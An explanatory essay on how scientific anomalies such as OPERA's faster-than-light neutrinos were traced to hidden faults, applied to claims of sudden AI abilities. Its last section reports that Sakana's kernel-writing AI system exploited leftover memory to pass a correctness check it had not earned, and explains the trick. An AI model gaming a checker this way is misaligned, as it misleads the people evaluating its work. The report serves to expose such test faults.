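# Early misreadings of scientific anomalies and their lessons for claims of sudden AI capabilities

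## Anomalies, their possible causes, and how to weigh them

A scientific anomaly is an observation that does not fit what the accepted account predicts. A few anomalies have changed science. Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory of gravity could not explain, and a satisfactory explanation came only with Einstein's general relativity. Most anomalies matter much less, and the astronomer Brown (2014), in *How myths and tabloids feed on anomalies in science*, attributed the vast majority to errors in data or method, or to a misreading of what existing theory implies.

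Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, face a similar problem. When a model does well at a task that every smaller model failed, it may have gained a new ability, or the result may come from the test's design or scoring. The difference matters for safety because developers cannot prepare for a dangerous ability that appears without warning.

Four kinds of cause can lie behind an anomaly:

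- **Chance.** Two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, both recorded too many pairs of photons at a mass of about 750 GeV, some 800 times that of a proton. As *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) recounts, the excess went away when more data came in.
- **A fault in the measurement.** For five years nobody at LEP, an earlier collider, realised that local trains were disturbing its measurements of the mass of the Z boson. Current leaking from the electric railway ran through the machine's vacuum pipe and altered its magnetic field.
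- **An ordinary cause nobody has thought of.** The Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft slowed slightly more than they should have on their way out of the solar system, and hundreds of papers followed, many of them proposing changes to gravity or relativity. The slowing was real. Heat radiating from the spacecraft was pushing on them.
- **Something new,** as with Mercury.

An *ordinary explanation*, in what follows, is one that needs only known kinds of causes, including error by the observers.

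Some people at first took three observations since 2011 for something new. The OPERA experiment in Italy timed neutrinos, very light particles that pass through rock, apparently travelling faster than light, but the team later found faults in its timing equipment. Boyajian's Star dimmed by about a fifth at irregular intervals, which prompted talk of alien megastructures until further observations pointed to dust. 'Oumuamua, the first interstellar object astronomers saw passing through the solar system, sped up slightly without a visible comet's tail, and most astronomers now think it was an unusual comet or something similar. A similar dispute in AI concerns emergent abilities, which Wei and colleagues defined in 2022 as abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Critics traced many of them to how the tests were scored.

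### What sigma measures

Physicists measure how far a result lies from expectation in standard deviations, or sigma, where one sigma is the typical size of the random scatter. They can convert that distance into a p-value, which *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (Cowan, 2013) defines as the probability of getting data at least as incompatible with the hypothesis under test as the data actually found, if that hypothesis is true. For a hypothesis of "nothing new here", two sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 2 percent and five sigma to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly one in 3.5 million.

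Five sigma is the usual threshold for announcing a discovery in particle physics. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes it as a convention that grew out of experience with systematic errors and with the flukes that turn up when physicists search in many places.

A p-value can be very different from the probability that nothing new is going on, though the two are easy to confuse. The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed an example, an old telepathy experiment, in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*. Gloria Stewart guessed 37,100 cards, each with a one-in-five chance of being right. Luck alone would give about 7,420 hits, with a standard deviation of 77. The experimenters reported 9,410, which is nearly 26 sigma too many. Jaynes still did not conclude that Stewart was telepathic, because deception and a range of other explanations would also produce the score, and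 all of them seemed likelier to begin with. A large sigma rules out chance, but it does not show which of the other three kinds of cause is at work.

### Errors that do not average out

The reason lies in the difference between two sorts of error. van Dyk and Lyons (2023), in *How to Incorporate Systematic Effects into Parameter Determination*, explain it with a pendulum. An experimenter can find the acceleration due to gravity, *g*, from the pendulum's length *L* and the time τ of one swing:

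*g* = 4π²*L*/τ²

Timings vary a little from one attempt to the next. This scatter is statistical error, and averaging over more attempts reduces it in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. If a faulty ruler gives lengths that are 1 percent too long, every value of *g* comes out 1 percent too high, at about 9.91 metres per second squared instead of 9.81. This is systematic error, which shifts every reading the same way. More data does not reduce it, and it adds no scatter that would reveal it.

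More data can make a systematic error more misleading. Suppose single attempts scatter by 0.05 (an invented figure). After 100 attempts the statistical error is 0.005, so the ruler's shift of 0.1 looks like a 20-sigma discovery about gravity. After 10,000 attempts it looks like 200 sigma. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) draws the same distinction between statistical and systematic uncertainty in machine learning, where systematic uncertainty persists even with infinite data until somebody corrects the assumption behind it.

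Careful experimenters check their ruler against a better one, correct for any error they find, and widen the error bar to cover the remaining doubt. They do the same for air resistance, the weight of a pendulum's string, and whatever else they can list. But an error bar can only include faults that somebody has listed. Researchers can measure how much is left out by checking how often independent measurements of the same quantity disagree by more than their error bars allow.

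*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. If errors followed a bell curve and researchers had estimated them correctly, fewer than one pair of measurements in a million would differ by more than five sigma. The actual share was 2.4 percent in particle physics, 2.0 percent in medicine, and 12 percent where separate laboratories had measured the same sample or standard. Selective publication cannot explain this if the underlying errors follow a bell curve, because journals would have to reject millions of studies for each false five-sigma result they printed. Bailey attributes the excess mainly to undetected faults. For example, a team at Germany's national metrology institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 sigma from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the cause to a plausible but wrong assumption about a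 single component.

Such faults survive checking because of how researchers check. They compare results across times, instruments and subgroups, which tends to catch any fault that makes the results disagree but misses one that affects them all in the same way. Great care helps. Leading national laboratories that share methods and regularly compare results have far fewer extreme disagreements, but Bailey expects about one result in a thousand to be off by more than five sigma even at that level of care.

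Requiring more sigma is therefore a weak defence. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, points out that if systematic error dominates a result and the team has underestimated it by a factor of two, a five-sigma claim is really 2.5 sigma and its p-value is 20,000 times larger. Lyons suggested different thresholds for different claims, from three sigma for a process that established theory predicts to more than eight for faster-than-light neutrinos. Lyons meant this suggestion to start a discussion, but the German measurement would have exceeded all of these thresholds. Lyons preferred methods that deal with uncertain systematic errors directly.

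### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The graded thresholds do reflect something sound, which is that a claim's plausibility before the measurement ought to count. Bayes' rule sets out how. For two rival explanations A and B, in the odds form that Lyons uses:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last factor is the prior odds, or how much more plausible A was than B before the data. The factor before it is the likelihood ratio, or how much more strongly A predicted the data than B did. Their product is the odds after the data.

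Suppose an experiment reports a startling effect at six sigma. For illustration, assume that the new effect has a prior probability of one in a million and, generously, that the experiment was certain to produce this result if the effect is real. Assume also that the equipment has a 1 in 20 chance of a hidden fault, and that 1 in 10 such faults would produce a shift of the right size. The fault explanation then has a weight of 1/20 × 1/10, or 1/200, against 1/1,000,000 for the new effect, so a fault is favoured by 5,000 to 1. Chance is negligible by comparison, at about one in a billion for six sigma.

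The team's natural response is to repeat the experiment, but doing so on the same equipment can't distinguish a steady fault from a new effect. Both would produce the same reading again, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Agreement from a separate instrument would shift the odds towards a new effect by a factor of 200, because an accidental match would require a second hidden fault of the right size, which has a probability of 1/200.

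| Further evidence | Odds, fault against new effect |
|---|---|
| None | 5,000 to 1 |
| Same equipment gives the same reading, any number of times | 5,000 to 1 |
| One independent instrument agrees | 25 to 1 |
| Two independent instruments agree | 1 to 8 |
| One independent instrument finds nothing | nearly 500,000 to 1 |

The last row assumes that the second instrument would miss a real effect only 1 percent of the time. The factor of 200 also assumes that the two instruments are fully independent. If they share a clock, a fault in it can affect both, and their agreement is then much weaker evidence.

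Repeating a test can weaken the conclusion it seems to support. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine a Roman pot dug up in Britain, equally likely to be British or Italian, and a laboratory test for British clay that is wrong 30 percent of the time. One pot in a hundred, however, comes from a workshop whose process makes the test come out positive 90 percent of the time, wherever the clay is from. Five positive results in a row make a British origin about 95 percent probable. After that, the probability falls, because a test this unreliable should have given a few negative results, and an unbroken run of positives becomes evidence that the pot came from the odd workshop. By the twentieth positive, the probability is down to about 62 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as the run continues.

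The rule that varied evidence beats repeated evidence has exceptions too. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* models an instrument as either biased or reliable with some random error, and finds that the rule still fails, though over a considerably smaller range than in earlier models.

The 5,000 to 1 odds also depend heavily on the one-in-a-million prior for the new effect. With a prior of one in 1,000, the same evidence would give odds of only 5 to 1 in favor of the fault, and one independent confirmation would settle the matter in favor of the new effect.

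### Explanations nobody has thought of

The worked example compared two named explanations and largely passed over the possibility of an ordinary cause that no one has thought of. *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, an essay on probability, retells a fable about such a cause. A teacher shows physics students a metal plate next to a hot radiator. The side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. The students suggest air currents or strange patterns of metals in the plate, but the teacher had turned the plate around before they came in.

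Philosophers call this the problem of unconceived alternatives. An older difficulty underlies it, which the French physicist Pierre Duhem described in the early twentieth century. A prediction always rests on a group of assumptions, so its failure alone does not show which assumption is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. At the time, nothing about the two anomalies showed that one was due to an unseen planet and the other to a failure of Newton's theory.

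The philosopher Kyle Stanford went further, arguing from the historical record that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when nobody had yet thought of a quite different one that their evidence supported equally well. He infers that we are probably in the same position now. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, denies that Stanford has shown such alternatives to be likely for the theories scientists accept today. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the danger depends on social and historical facts, such as how a scientific community is organised and how long a theory has been around.

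Dellsén's point also applies well to single anomalies, where the lack of a known explanation can be strong evidence or almost none. In 1957 the astronomer William Sinton took some dark bands in the spectrum of Mars as a sign of vegetation and called plant life there "extremely likely". Within a decade others had traced the bands to deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in the Earth's own atmosphere. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues argue from such cases in *Confidence of Life Detection* that we should ask of any claim by elimination how thoroughly anyone has searched for ordinary explanations. Finding none is strong evidence if many teams have looked for decades, but very weak evidence if the search has barely begun. Stanford accepts that scientists are often right to be confident that they have exhausted the plausible explanations.

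Bayes' rule gives the odds between two named explanations regardless of what other explanations are possible. But the probability of either one depends on all the alternatives, including those for which nobody can supply a prior or a likelihood. So odds of 5,000 to 1 favoring the fault over the new effect do not make the fault 99.98 percent certain, because the cause may be something else.

Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, considers astronomers who look for a chemical sign of life on other planets without knowing the share of planets where life produces the sign or the share where something lifeless does. They would need at least about 10,000 planets before they could have strong evidence of life, but a planned space telescope would survey only about 25. Kipping proposes comparing two groups of planets that differ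 in how likely they are to have life but not in how often something else mimics it. With 24 planets, 24 percent of the possible outcomes would then count as strong evidence. Astronomers would not need to know what the lifeless cause is, because a cause that acts equally on both groups cannot explain a difference between them. They would still have to defend the assumption that it acts equally.

### The vocabulary of language models

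A language model predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process to produce the model's answer.

Developers use a quantity called the *loss* to measure how badly a model predicts. For each token in a test text, they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and then they average over the text. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and at one quarter the loss is 1.39. *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* explains the logarithm with the example of a forecaster who gives 60 percent to a green flash and then 25 percent to a blue one, which makes 15 percent for the pair. If the total score must be the same whether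 a judge scores the two forecasts separately or as one combined forecast, the score has to be logarithmic, because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The loss is this score with the sign reversed. It is also continuous, so even a small improvement in prediction lowers it.

A *training run* is the process of producing one model. It starts from random internal numbers, called weights, and adjusts them over a large amount of text to reduce the loss. The *random seed* fixes the chance elements, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models. *Scale* means the size of a model, usually counted in weights, or the amount of computation used to train it.

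Researchers test a model's abilities with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule, called the *metric*, for scoring the model's outputs. One common metric, *exact match*, gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so a long multiplication with one wrong digit scores zero.

A claim of a sudden ability usually rests on a graph of benchmark score against scale, in which the score stays near the floor for small models and then climbs steeply. All four kinds of cause can produce that shape. The climb may be due to chance, such as a lucky seed, or to a fault in the measurement, such as *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. It may have an ordinary cause that nobody has considered, or the model may really have begun to do something that smaller ones could not. The prior of one in a million from physics does not apply here. Larger models have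 often done things that smaller ones could not, so a new ability is not very surprising in itself, and a sceptic has to find a fault rather than presume one.

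## A fault in the timing chain: the faster-than-light neutrinos

Finding a fault can be slow even when nearly everyone is sure there is one. In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that neutrinos from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had reached the Gran Sasso laboratory in central Italy about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. Few physicists thought the neutrinos had travelled faster than light. It still took the team until December to find a fault of about the right size, and until the following March to show that it had been there all along.

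### How OPERA timed the neutrinos

CERN and Gran Sasso are 730 km apart, a distance light would cover in about 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos' apparent lead of 60 nanoseconds was one part in 40,000 of that time, equivalent to 18 metres of travel. Surveyors had measured the distance to within 20 cm, which light crosses in less than a nanosecond, so the result depended almost entirely on the clocks.

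Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, described the timing chain, which had five main links:

1. An accelerator at CERN fired protons at a graphite target in pulses lasting 10.5 microseconds. The collisions made short-lived particles, which decayed into neutrinos. A sensor upstream of the target recorded how each pulse rose and fell.
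2. Each laboratory had a GPS receiver and a caesium atomic clock. Both receivers timed signals from the same satellites, which let the team compare the two clocks to within about 2 nanoseconds. The Swiss national metrology institute calibrated this link in 2008, and its German counterpart checked it in 2011.
3. The detector was under a mountain, where GPS signals do not reach. Every millisecond, equipment on the surface therefore sent a pulse of light down 8.3 km of optical fibre. The signal took about 41,000 nanoseconds to get through to the underground clock, and the team allowed for this delay.
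4. The underground master clock took its time from these pulses. Its own oscillator then counted the nanoseconds within each 0.6-second cycle of data-taking, after which the count restarted.
5. When a neutrino struck the detector or the rock in front of it, the charged particles from the collision made plastic strips light up. The electronics stamped the flash with the master clock's time.

The team could not tell which proton in a pulse had led to a particular neutrino, so they added together the shapes of the pulses behind about 16,000 detected neutrinos and shifted the combined shape in time until it best matched the neutrinos' arrival times. The size of that shift gave the flight time.

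To avoid biasing the result, they also ran the analysis with 2006 settings they knew were out of date until every calibration was complete. This gave a meaningless initial lead of 1,048.5 nanoseconds, which the new calibrations reduced to 60.7. That figure had a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4, which put it 6.0 sigma from zero.

The neutrinos' lead was about the same by day and by night, and in summer and the rest of the running season, but such comparisons can't reveal a fault that affects every reading alike. The error budget allowed 5 nanoseconds for the proton sensor at CERN but only 1 for the fibre, where the main fault turned out to be. The team had reason to choose such a small figure, because they had measured the fibre's delay with a second fibre and with a portable atomic clock, and the results agreed. But they took those measurements in 2006 and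 2007, and the connection at the end of the fibre changed in 2008.

### What the team claimed and what others made of it

Adam and colleagues wrote that they knew of no systematic error that could explain the early arrival, and that they would keep looking for one. They added that they "deliberately do not attempt any theoretical or phenomenological interpretation of the results". But the physicist Strassler (2012) recalled in *OPERA* that the press widely took the result as a violation of Einstein's speed limit, while most scientists thought it very unlikely to be right. Gizmodo later wrote in *Two leaders of "Faster-Than-Light" Neutrino Team Resign* that the team had announced that it had "observed neutrinos traveling faster than the speed of light".

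Physicists had good reason to doubt OPERA's result. In 1987 detectors on Earth picked up neutrinos from supernova 1987A, an exploding star about 168,000 light years away. The neutrinos arrived within hours of the light, which showed that their speed matched light's to within 2 parts in a billion. If they had outpaced light by as much as OPERA's neutrinos appeared to, they would have arrived about four years before it. But OPERA's neutrinos had well over a thousand times more energy, so an effect that grew with energy might have been too small to notice in 1987. OPERA's own data showed no sign of such growth but could not exclude it. The neutrinos' lead over light was 53 nanoseconds for the lower-energy half of one sample and 67 for the higher-energy half, with errors of about 18 on each.

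Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow argued that neutrinos moving faster than light should lose energy, mostly by emitting electron-positron pairs, much as a particle gives off light when it moves through water faster than light does. Physicists at ICARUS, another Gran Sasso detector in the same beam, looked for such pairs and found none. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili et al., 2012) noted that this result limited any excess speed to about a thousandth of what OPERA had reported.

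That limit depended on the assumption that faster-than-light neutrinos would otherwise obey familiar physics, so a theory that departed further from familiar physics could avoid it. In Bayesian terms, the supernova and the missing pairs made the prior odds of a new effect very low, but they did not help locate the fault.

Outsiders suggested many possible causes, and some assumed that the team had made elementary mistakes. One theorist wondered whether the team had forgotten that the particles in the beam decay into neutrinos at varying points, a suggestion that the blog post *Experimentalists Aren't Idiots* called insulting. Adam and colleagues had calculated this effect and found that it was well under a nanosecond. Van Elburg blamed the motion of the clocks on the GPS satellites and predicted an error of about 64 nanoseconds, close to the observed discrepancy. That explanation was wrong,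 since later measurements that relied on the same GPS link showed no such error.

### A repeat with the same clock

One objection deserved a test. The result depended on matching a long proton pulse to the neutrinos' arrival times, and a subtle distortion of the pulse might have shifted the match. Between 22 October and 6 November 2011, CERN sent protons in bunches only 3 nanoseconds long, 524 nanoseconds apart, so that the team could match each neutrino to its own bunch. The beam was about 60 times weaker than usual, but 20 neutrinos were enough for the test. Science News' *Loose cable blamed for speedy neutrinos* reported that they again seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early.

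In November the team released a revised paper with a main result of 57.8 nanoseconds, and reported in the abstract that a new test had confirmed it. The test had confirmed only the statistics, because every timestamp still came through the same fibre and the same master clock, and a fault in either would have produced the same 60 nanoseconds. A photograph taken for some other purpose on 13 October, nine days before the new test began, shows that the fibre's connector was not fully screwed in.

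### Two faults that partly cancelled

Between 6 and 8 December the OPERA team measured the fibre's delay again and found it about 70 nanoseconds longer than in 2007. On 13 December they screwed the connector in fully, and the delay returned to its old value. Strassler and readers who had gone through the team's workshop slides pieced together this sequence in *OPERA's Timing Issue Confirmed* (2012).

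A light sensor at the end of the fibre converted each pulse into a voltage that built up as the light arrived, and the circuit registered the pulse when the voltage crossed a threshold. With the connector loose, less light reached the sensor, so the voltage rose more slowly and crossed the threshold about 73 nanoseconds late. This put the master clock behind by the same amount, so it gave every neutrino a timestamp about 73 nanoseconds too early.

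The team also found that the master clock's oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, which made neutrinos look late. The error grew to as much as 74 nanoseconds over each 0.6-second cycle, so its size depended on when in the cycle a neutrino arrived. Eric Shumard, one of Strassler's readers, calculated the effect for the short-bunch test, in which the neutrinos arrived on average 75 milliseconds into the cycle. By then the clock had gained only about 9 nanoseconds, which left a false lead of about 64 nanoseconds.

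*A Confusing Light OPERA*, a post by a physicist who works with optics, explains why the loose cable was harder to catch than newspapers made it sound. Loosening an electrical cable can easily delay a signal, but light crosses a gap in an optical connection at the speed of light, so a delay of 73 nanoseconds would need a gap of more than 20 metres. The fault came from a dimmer pulse combined with a slow circuit. One commenter on the post pointed out that the timing signal took 100 nanoseconds or more to rise even when the connection was good, and thought it outrageous to challenge relativity over a few tens of nanoseconds without first switching to faster equipment, which was easy to buy.

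When the news came out in February 2012, early reports treated the cable as the whole answer. *superluminal neutrinos not quite dead* (2012) pointed out that CERN's own message named two problems, one of which could have made the anomaly larger, and promised new measurements in May. Strassler's blog, Of Particular Significance, added that nobody had shown that the connector and the oscillator had stayed in the same state throughout three years of data and the short-bunch test, and that a connector that moved about should not have given 60 nanoseconds both times.

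### Muons through the mountain

The answer came from muons produced by cosmic rays striking the atmosphere, which had nothing to do with CERN. Muons are heavier relatives of the electron, and the mountain stops nearly all of those that come in sideways, but the rock towards the town of Teramo is thin enough to let some through. That line happens to run through OPERA and then LVD, a detector about 160 metres away built to detect neutrinos from exploding stars. A single muon crossed both detectors about once every four days.

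The trip between the detectors should always take the same time. If the gap between the two timestamps changed, one of the clocks must have shifted. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, went back through 1,207 days of shared data and found 306 of these muons:

| Period | Muons | LVD time minus OPERA time (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2007 | 18 | 577 ± 10 |
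| January–April 2008 | 14 | 584 ± 20 |
| May–August 2008 | 23 | 628 ± 11 |
| September–December 2008 | 25 | 669 ± 11 |
| June–November 2009 | 47 | 669 ± 9 |
| 2010 | 63 | 670 ± 8 |
| 2011 | 107 | 667 ± 5 |
| January–March 2012 | 9 | 567 ± 16 |

LVD times a single muon only to within about 50 nanoseconds, but averaging reduced the error. The gap was 73 ± 9 nanoseconds larger from August 2008 to December 2011 than in the periods before and after, a difference of 8 sigma. That period covered all of OPERA's neutrino data, and the extra gap disappeared after the team tightened the connector. The fault had been steady for more than three years, so Strassler's worry that it varied over time was unfounded.

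The muons also showed the second fault. They arrived at random points in the 0.6-second cycle, and OPERA's timestamps for them drifted by 114 ± 14 nanoseconds per second of the cycle, consistent with the 124 nanoseconds per second that the team had measured directly on the oscillator.

This check did not use the neutrino beam, the GPS link between the laboratories or the distance to CERN. Most of the muons had already passed through both detectors by September 2011. Strassler asked why nobody had made the comparison before the announcement, and whether it was harder than it looked or the team had overlooked it.

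### ICARUS and the corrected result

ICARUS had also timed neutrinos during the short-bunch run. It detected only seven, which arrived an average of 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 9.0. The result was consistent with neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

ICARUS was only partly independent of OPERA. It used the same beam, the same timing equipment at CERN and the same GPS link, which the OPERA team and CERN had installed. It had its own detector and its own underground path for the timing signal, which its team calibrated in December 2011. If ICARUS had also found a 60-nanosecond lead, the shared GPS link could still have been the cause. Finding no lead was much more informative. One of Strassler's readers observed that ICARUS could be wrong only if neutrinos were faster than light and ICARUS had an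 error of exactly the size needed to hide it. The result also suggested that the fault was in equipment only OPERA used, because a fault in the shared equipment should have affected both detectors.

Adam and colleagues corrected for both faults in the final version of their paper, in July 2012. The neutrinos' lead fell from 57.8 nanoseconds to 6.5, with errors of 7.4 (statistical) and about 8 (systematic), so it was compatible with zero. The 20 neutrinos from the short-bunch test now came out 1.9 ± 3.7 nanoseconds late. CERN had provided another two weeks of short bunches in May, and the team had installed a faster converter at the end of the fibre. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) reported the outcome of that run, the most precise of the series.

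| Measurement | Shared with the original | Different | Lead over light (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA, short bunches, 2011 | GPS link, fibre connection, master clock, detector | Proton pulses | About 60 |
| ICARUS, short bunches, 2011 | CERN timing, GPS link | Underground timing path, detector | 0.3 ± 4.9 ± 9.0 |
| OPERA, short bunches, 2012 | GPS link, detector | Repaired connection, faster converter, monitored clock | 0.6 ± 0.4 ± 3.0 |

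### Whether the team should have announced

OPERA's leaders announced the result before peer review or independent confirmation. The broadcaster VOA reported that the spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, drew criticism for this even though he had called for more research and urged other scientists to challenge the finding.

OPERA had reason to announce its result. Other groups could not test a claim they had not heard about, and Antonello and colleagues credited the result with prompting the new measurements. A collaboration of well over a hundred people might not have kept it secret anyway.

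Strassler thought the team should have checked every link in the timing chain before holding a press conference. Between September and November they reviewed their statistics and their use of relativity, among other things. They turned to the timing chain only in December, and quickly found the problem. His readers pointed to a report in *Science* in which unnamed sources said some members had wanted to recheck the measurement before the paper went to a journal in November, but the leaders had resisted. Strassler was not sure the report was right, and suggested the leaders might have thought the timing chain a less likely source of the error.

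Antonino Zichichi of LVD argued that the more interesting a result is, the more careful an experimenter must be about telling anyone. In *Time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, Zichichi (2012) gave an example from the 1990s, when his group found extra muons while looking towards the centre of the galaxy. They could have published this as a discovery about the galactic centre, but they kept looking and found that the cause was the mountain's thin rock towards Teramo.

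The argument for openness is strongest for tests that a team cannot do alone, such as the ICARUS measurement. It does little to excuse the OPERA team for not checking the fibre sooner, because the team could measure the delay in the fibre in a few days with methods it had used before. When it finally did so, it found the fault without outside help. Luca Stanco, a member of the team, told Science News that they should have framed the results more cautiously.

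The faults became public in February, more than two months after the team had measured the extra delay, and some of Strassler's readers thought the wait was worse than the original mistake. Strassler agreed that the wait needed an explanation, but he was more sympathetic because the two faults worked in opposite directions and the team did not yet understand how a loose fibre could cause a steady delay.

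In late March OPERA's board held votes of no confidence in Ereditato and in Dario Autiero, who had led the speed measurement. Stanco told Physics World that 55 percent had voted against Ereditato, which fits the count of 16 out of 29 that Gizmodo relayed, but *L'uomo dei neutrini più veloci della luce ha lasciato l'incarico* (Greco, 2012) says that a majority reaffirmed its confidence in him. The motion fell short of the two thirds it needed, but Ereditato resigned anyway. Autiero followed on 30 March, a day later according to *OPERA Leaders Step Down* (Physics and Physicists, 2012). The team publicly posted the analyses confirming both faults that same day (Reich, *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*). Autiero said that media attention had worsened old tensions within the collaboration (Commissariat, 2012, *Have superluminal claims been put to rest*). Strassler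 doubted that either man had resigned over the mistake itself and thought that the way they had handled it mattered more.

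## Faults in AI tests that look like new abilities

OPERA's result depended on a chain of clocks and cables, and one loose fibre was enough to shift every reading. An AI test score comes out of a chain too. A developer trains a model on a body of text. A tester gives it a task, often with software tools and a limit on how much it may write. A program or a person then checks the answer. The score means something only next to a baseline, such as an older model's score or what people already knew. Each of these five links can go wrong:

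| Link | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| Training data | It contains the test questions or their answers |
| Task | It is easier than its description, or it has no solution |
| Tools and environment | The model can reach the answers or tamper with the test, or a limit cuts its answer short |
| Answer checker | It accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones |
| Baseline | The figure for comparison is too low or too high |

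*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16 percent came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Error bars would help readers judge whether a result could be due to chance, but they would not reveal most of the faults in the table, which are systematic errors.

### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote on X that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Paul Erdős was a twentieth-century mathematician who left behind many unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,100 of them on a website and labels each one open or solved.

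Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, which the website listed as "open" only because Bloom was unaware of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

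The fault was in the baseline, and it arose as people passed the news along. Mark Sellke, one of the two mathematicians who ran the searches, had posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", which was true. Weil changed this to "previously unsolved". Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney later explained in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that they had given GPT-5 each problem's web page and told it to search the internet for a solution even though the problem was labelled open. The task was therefore a literature search from the start.

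Some critics understated what the model had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. But the model had supplied references, and finding them took some skill. The solution to one problem was in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German. Another solution came from a paper that proved a more general result and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem.

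The same report by OpenAI's collaborators describes a case that was harder to catch because GPT-5 gave no reference. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant and correct proof of half the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was identical to Alon's. This is contamination outside any benchmark, and two experts in the subject had missed it.

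Google DeepMind's researchers measured how often such things happen. In December 2025 Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
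| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers solved a misprinted, flawed or misread version of the question, often a trivial one. Checking whether the remaining solutions already existed was the slowest step. As the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts, its count of new solutions fell from nine to five.

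Aletheia had solved three of the other eight, apparently by itself, before people found earlier solutions. One was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team read Aletheia's logs and saw no sign that it had looked up the answer, but they could not rule out what they called "subconscious plagiarism" from its training data.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate. The 13 include both solutions and results found in existing literature, and nobody has established that all 700 problems were open.

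For some AI solutions, this kind of search has found no earlier solution. In January 2026, AI systems solved Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum participant who had often found earlier solutions to problems AI had supposedly solved looked for one and found none. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and the methods as known, but the solution seems to be new. A conclusion from the October episode that AI could only look up mathematics would therefore have been wrong within three months, and AI systems proved far harder results later that year.

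### A program that skipped the check

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write and improve *kernels*, the small programs that carry out basic operations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run. Sakana AI reported speed-ups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another, compared with PyTorch, the software that most researchers use. The median speed-up across 250 tasks was 1.34 times.

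Outsiders tried the kernels and could not reproduce the largest gains. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, wrote on X that a kernel listed as 150 times faster was really three times slower. He added that Sakana's own two benchmark runs had produced wildly different results, which should have made the team stop and think. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported that Sakana then admitted its system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

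Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a trick of this type on KernelBench, the benchmark that Sakana used. If the checker runs the trusted PyTorch version first, the correct answer can remain in the chip's memory. A kernel that does nothing may then get the same stretch of memory for its output. The checker reads the old answer there, marks it correct and records a very short running time.

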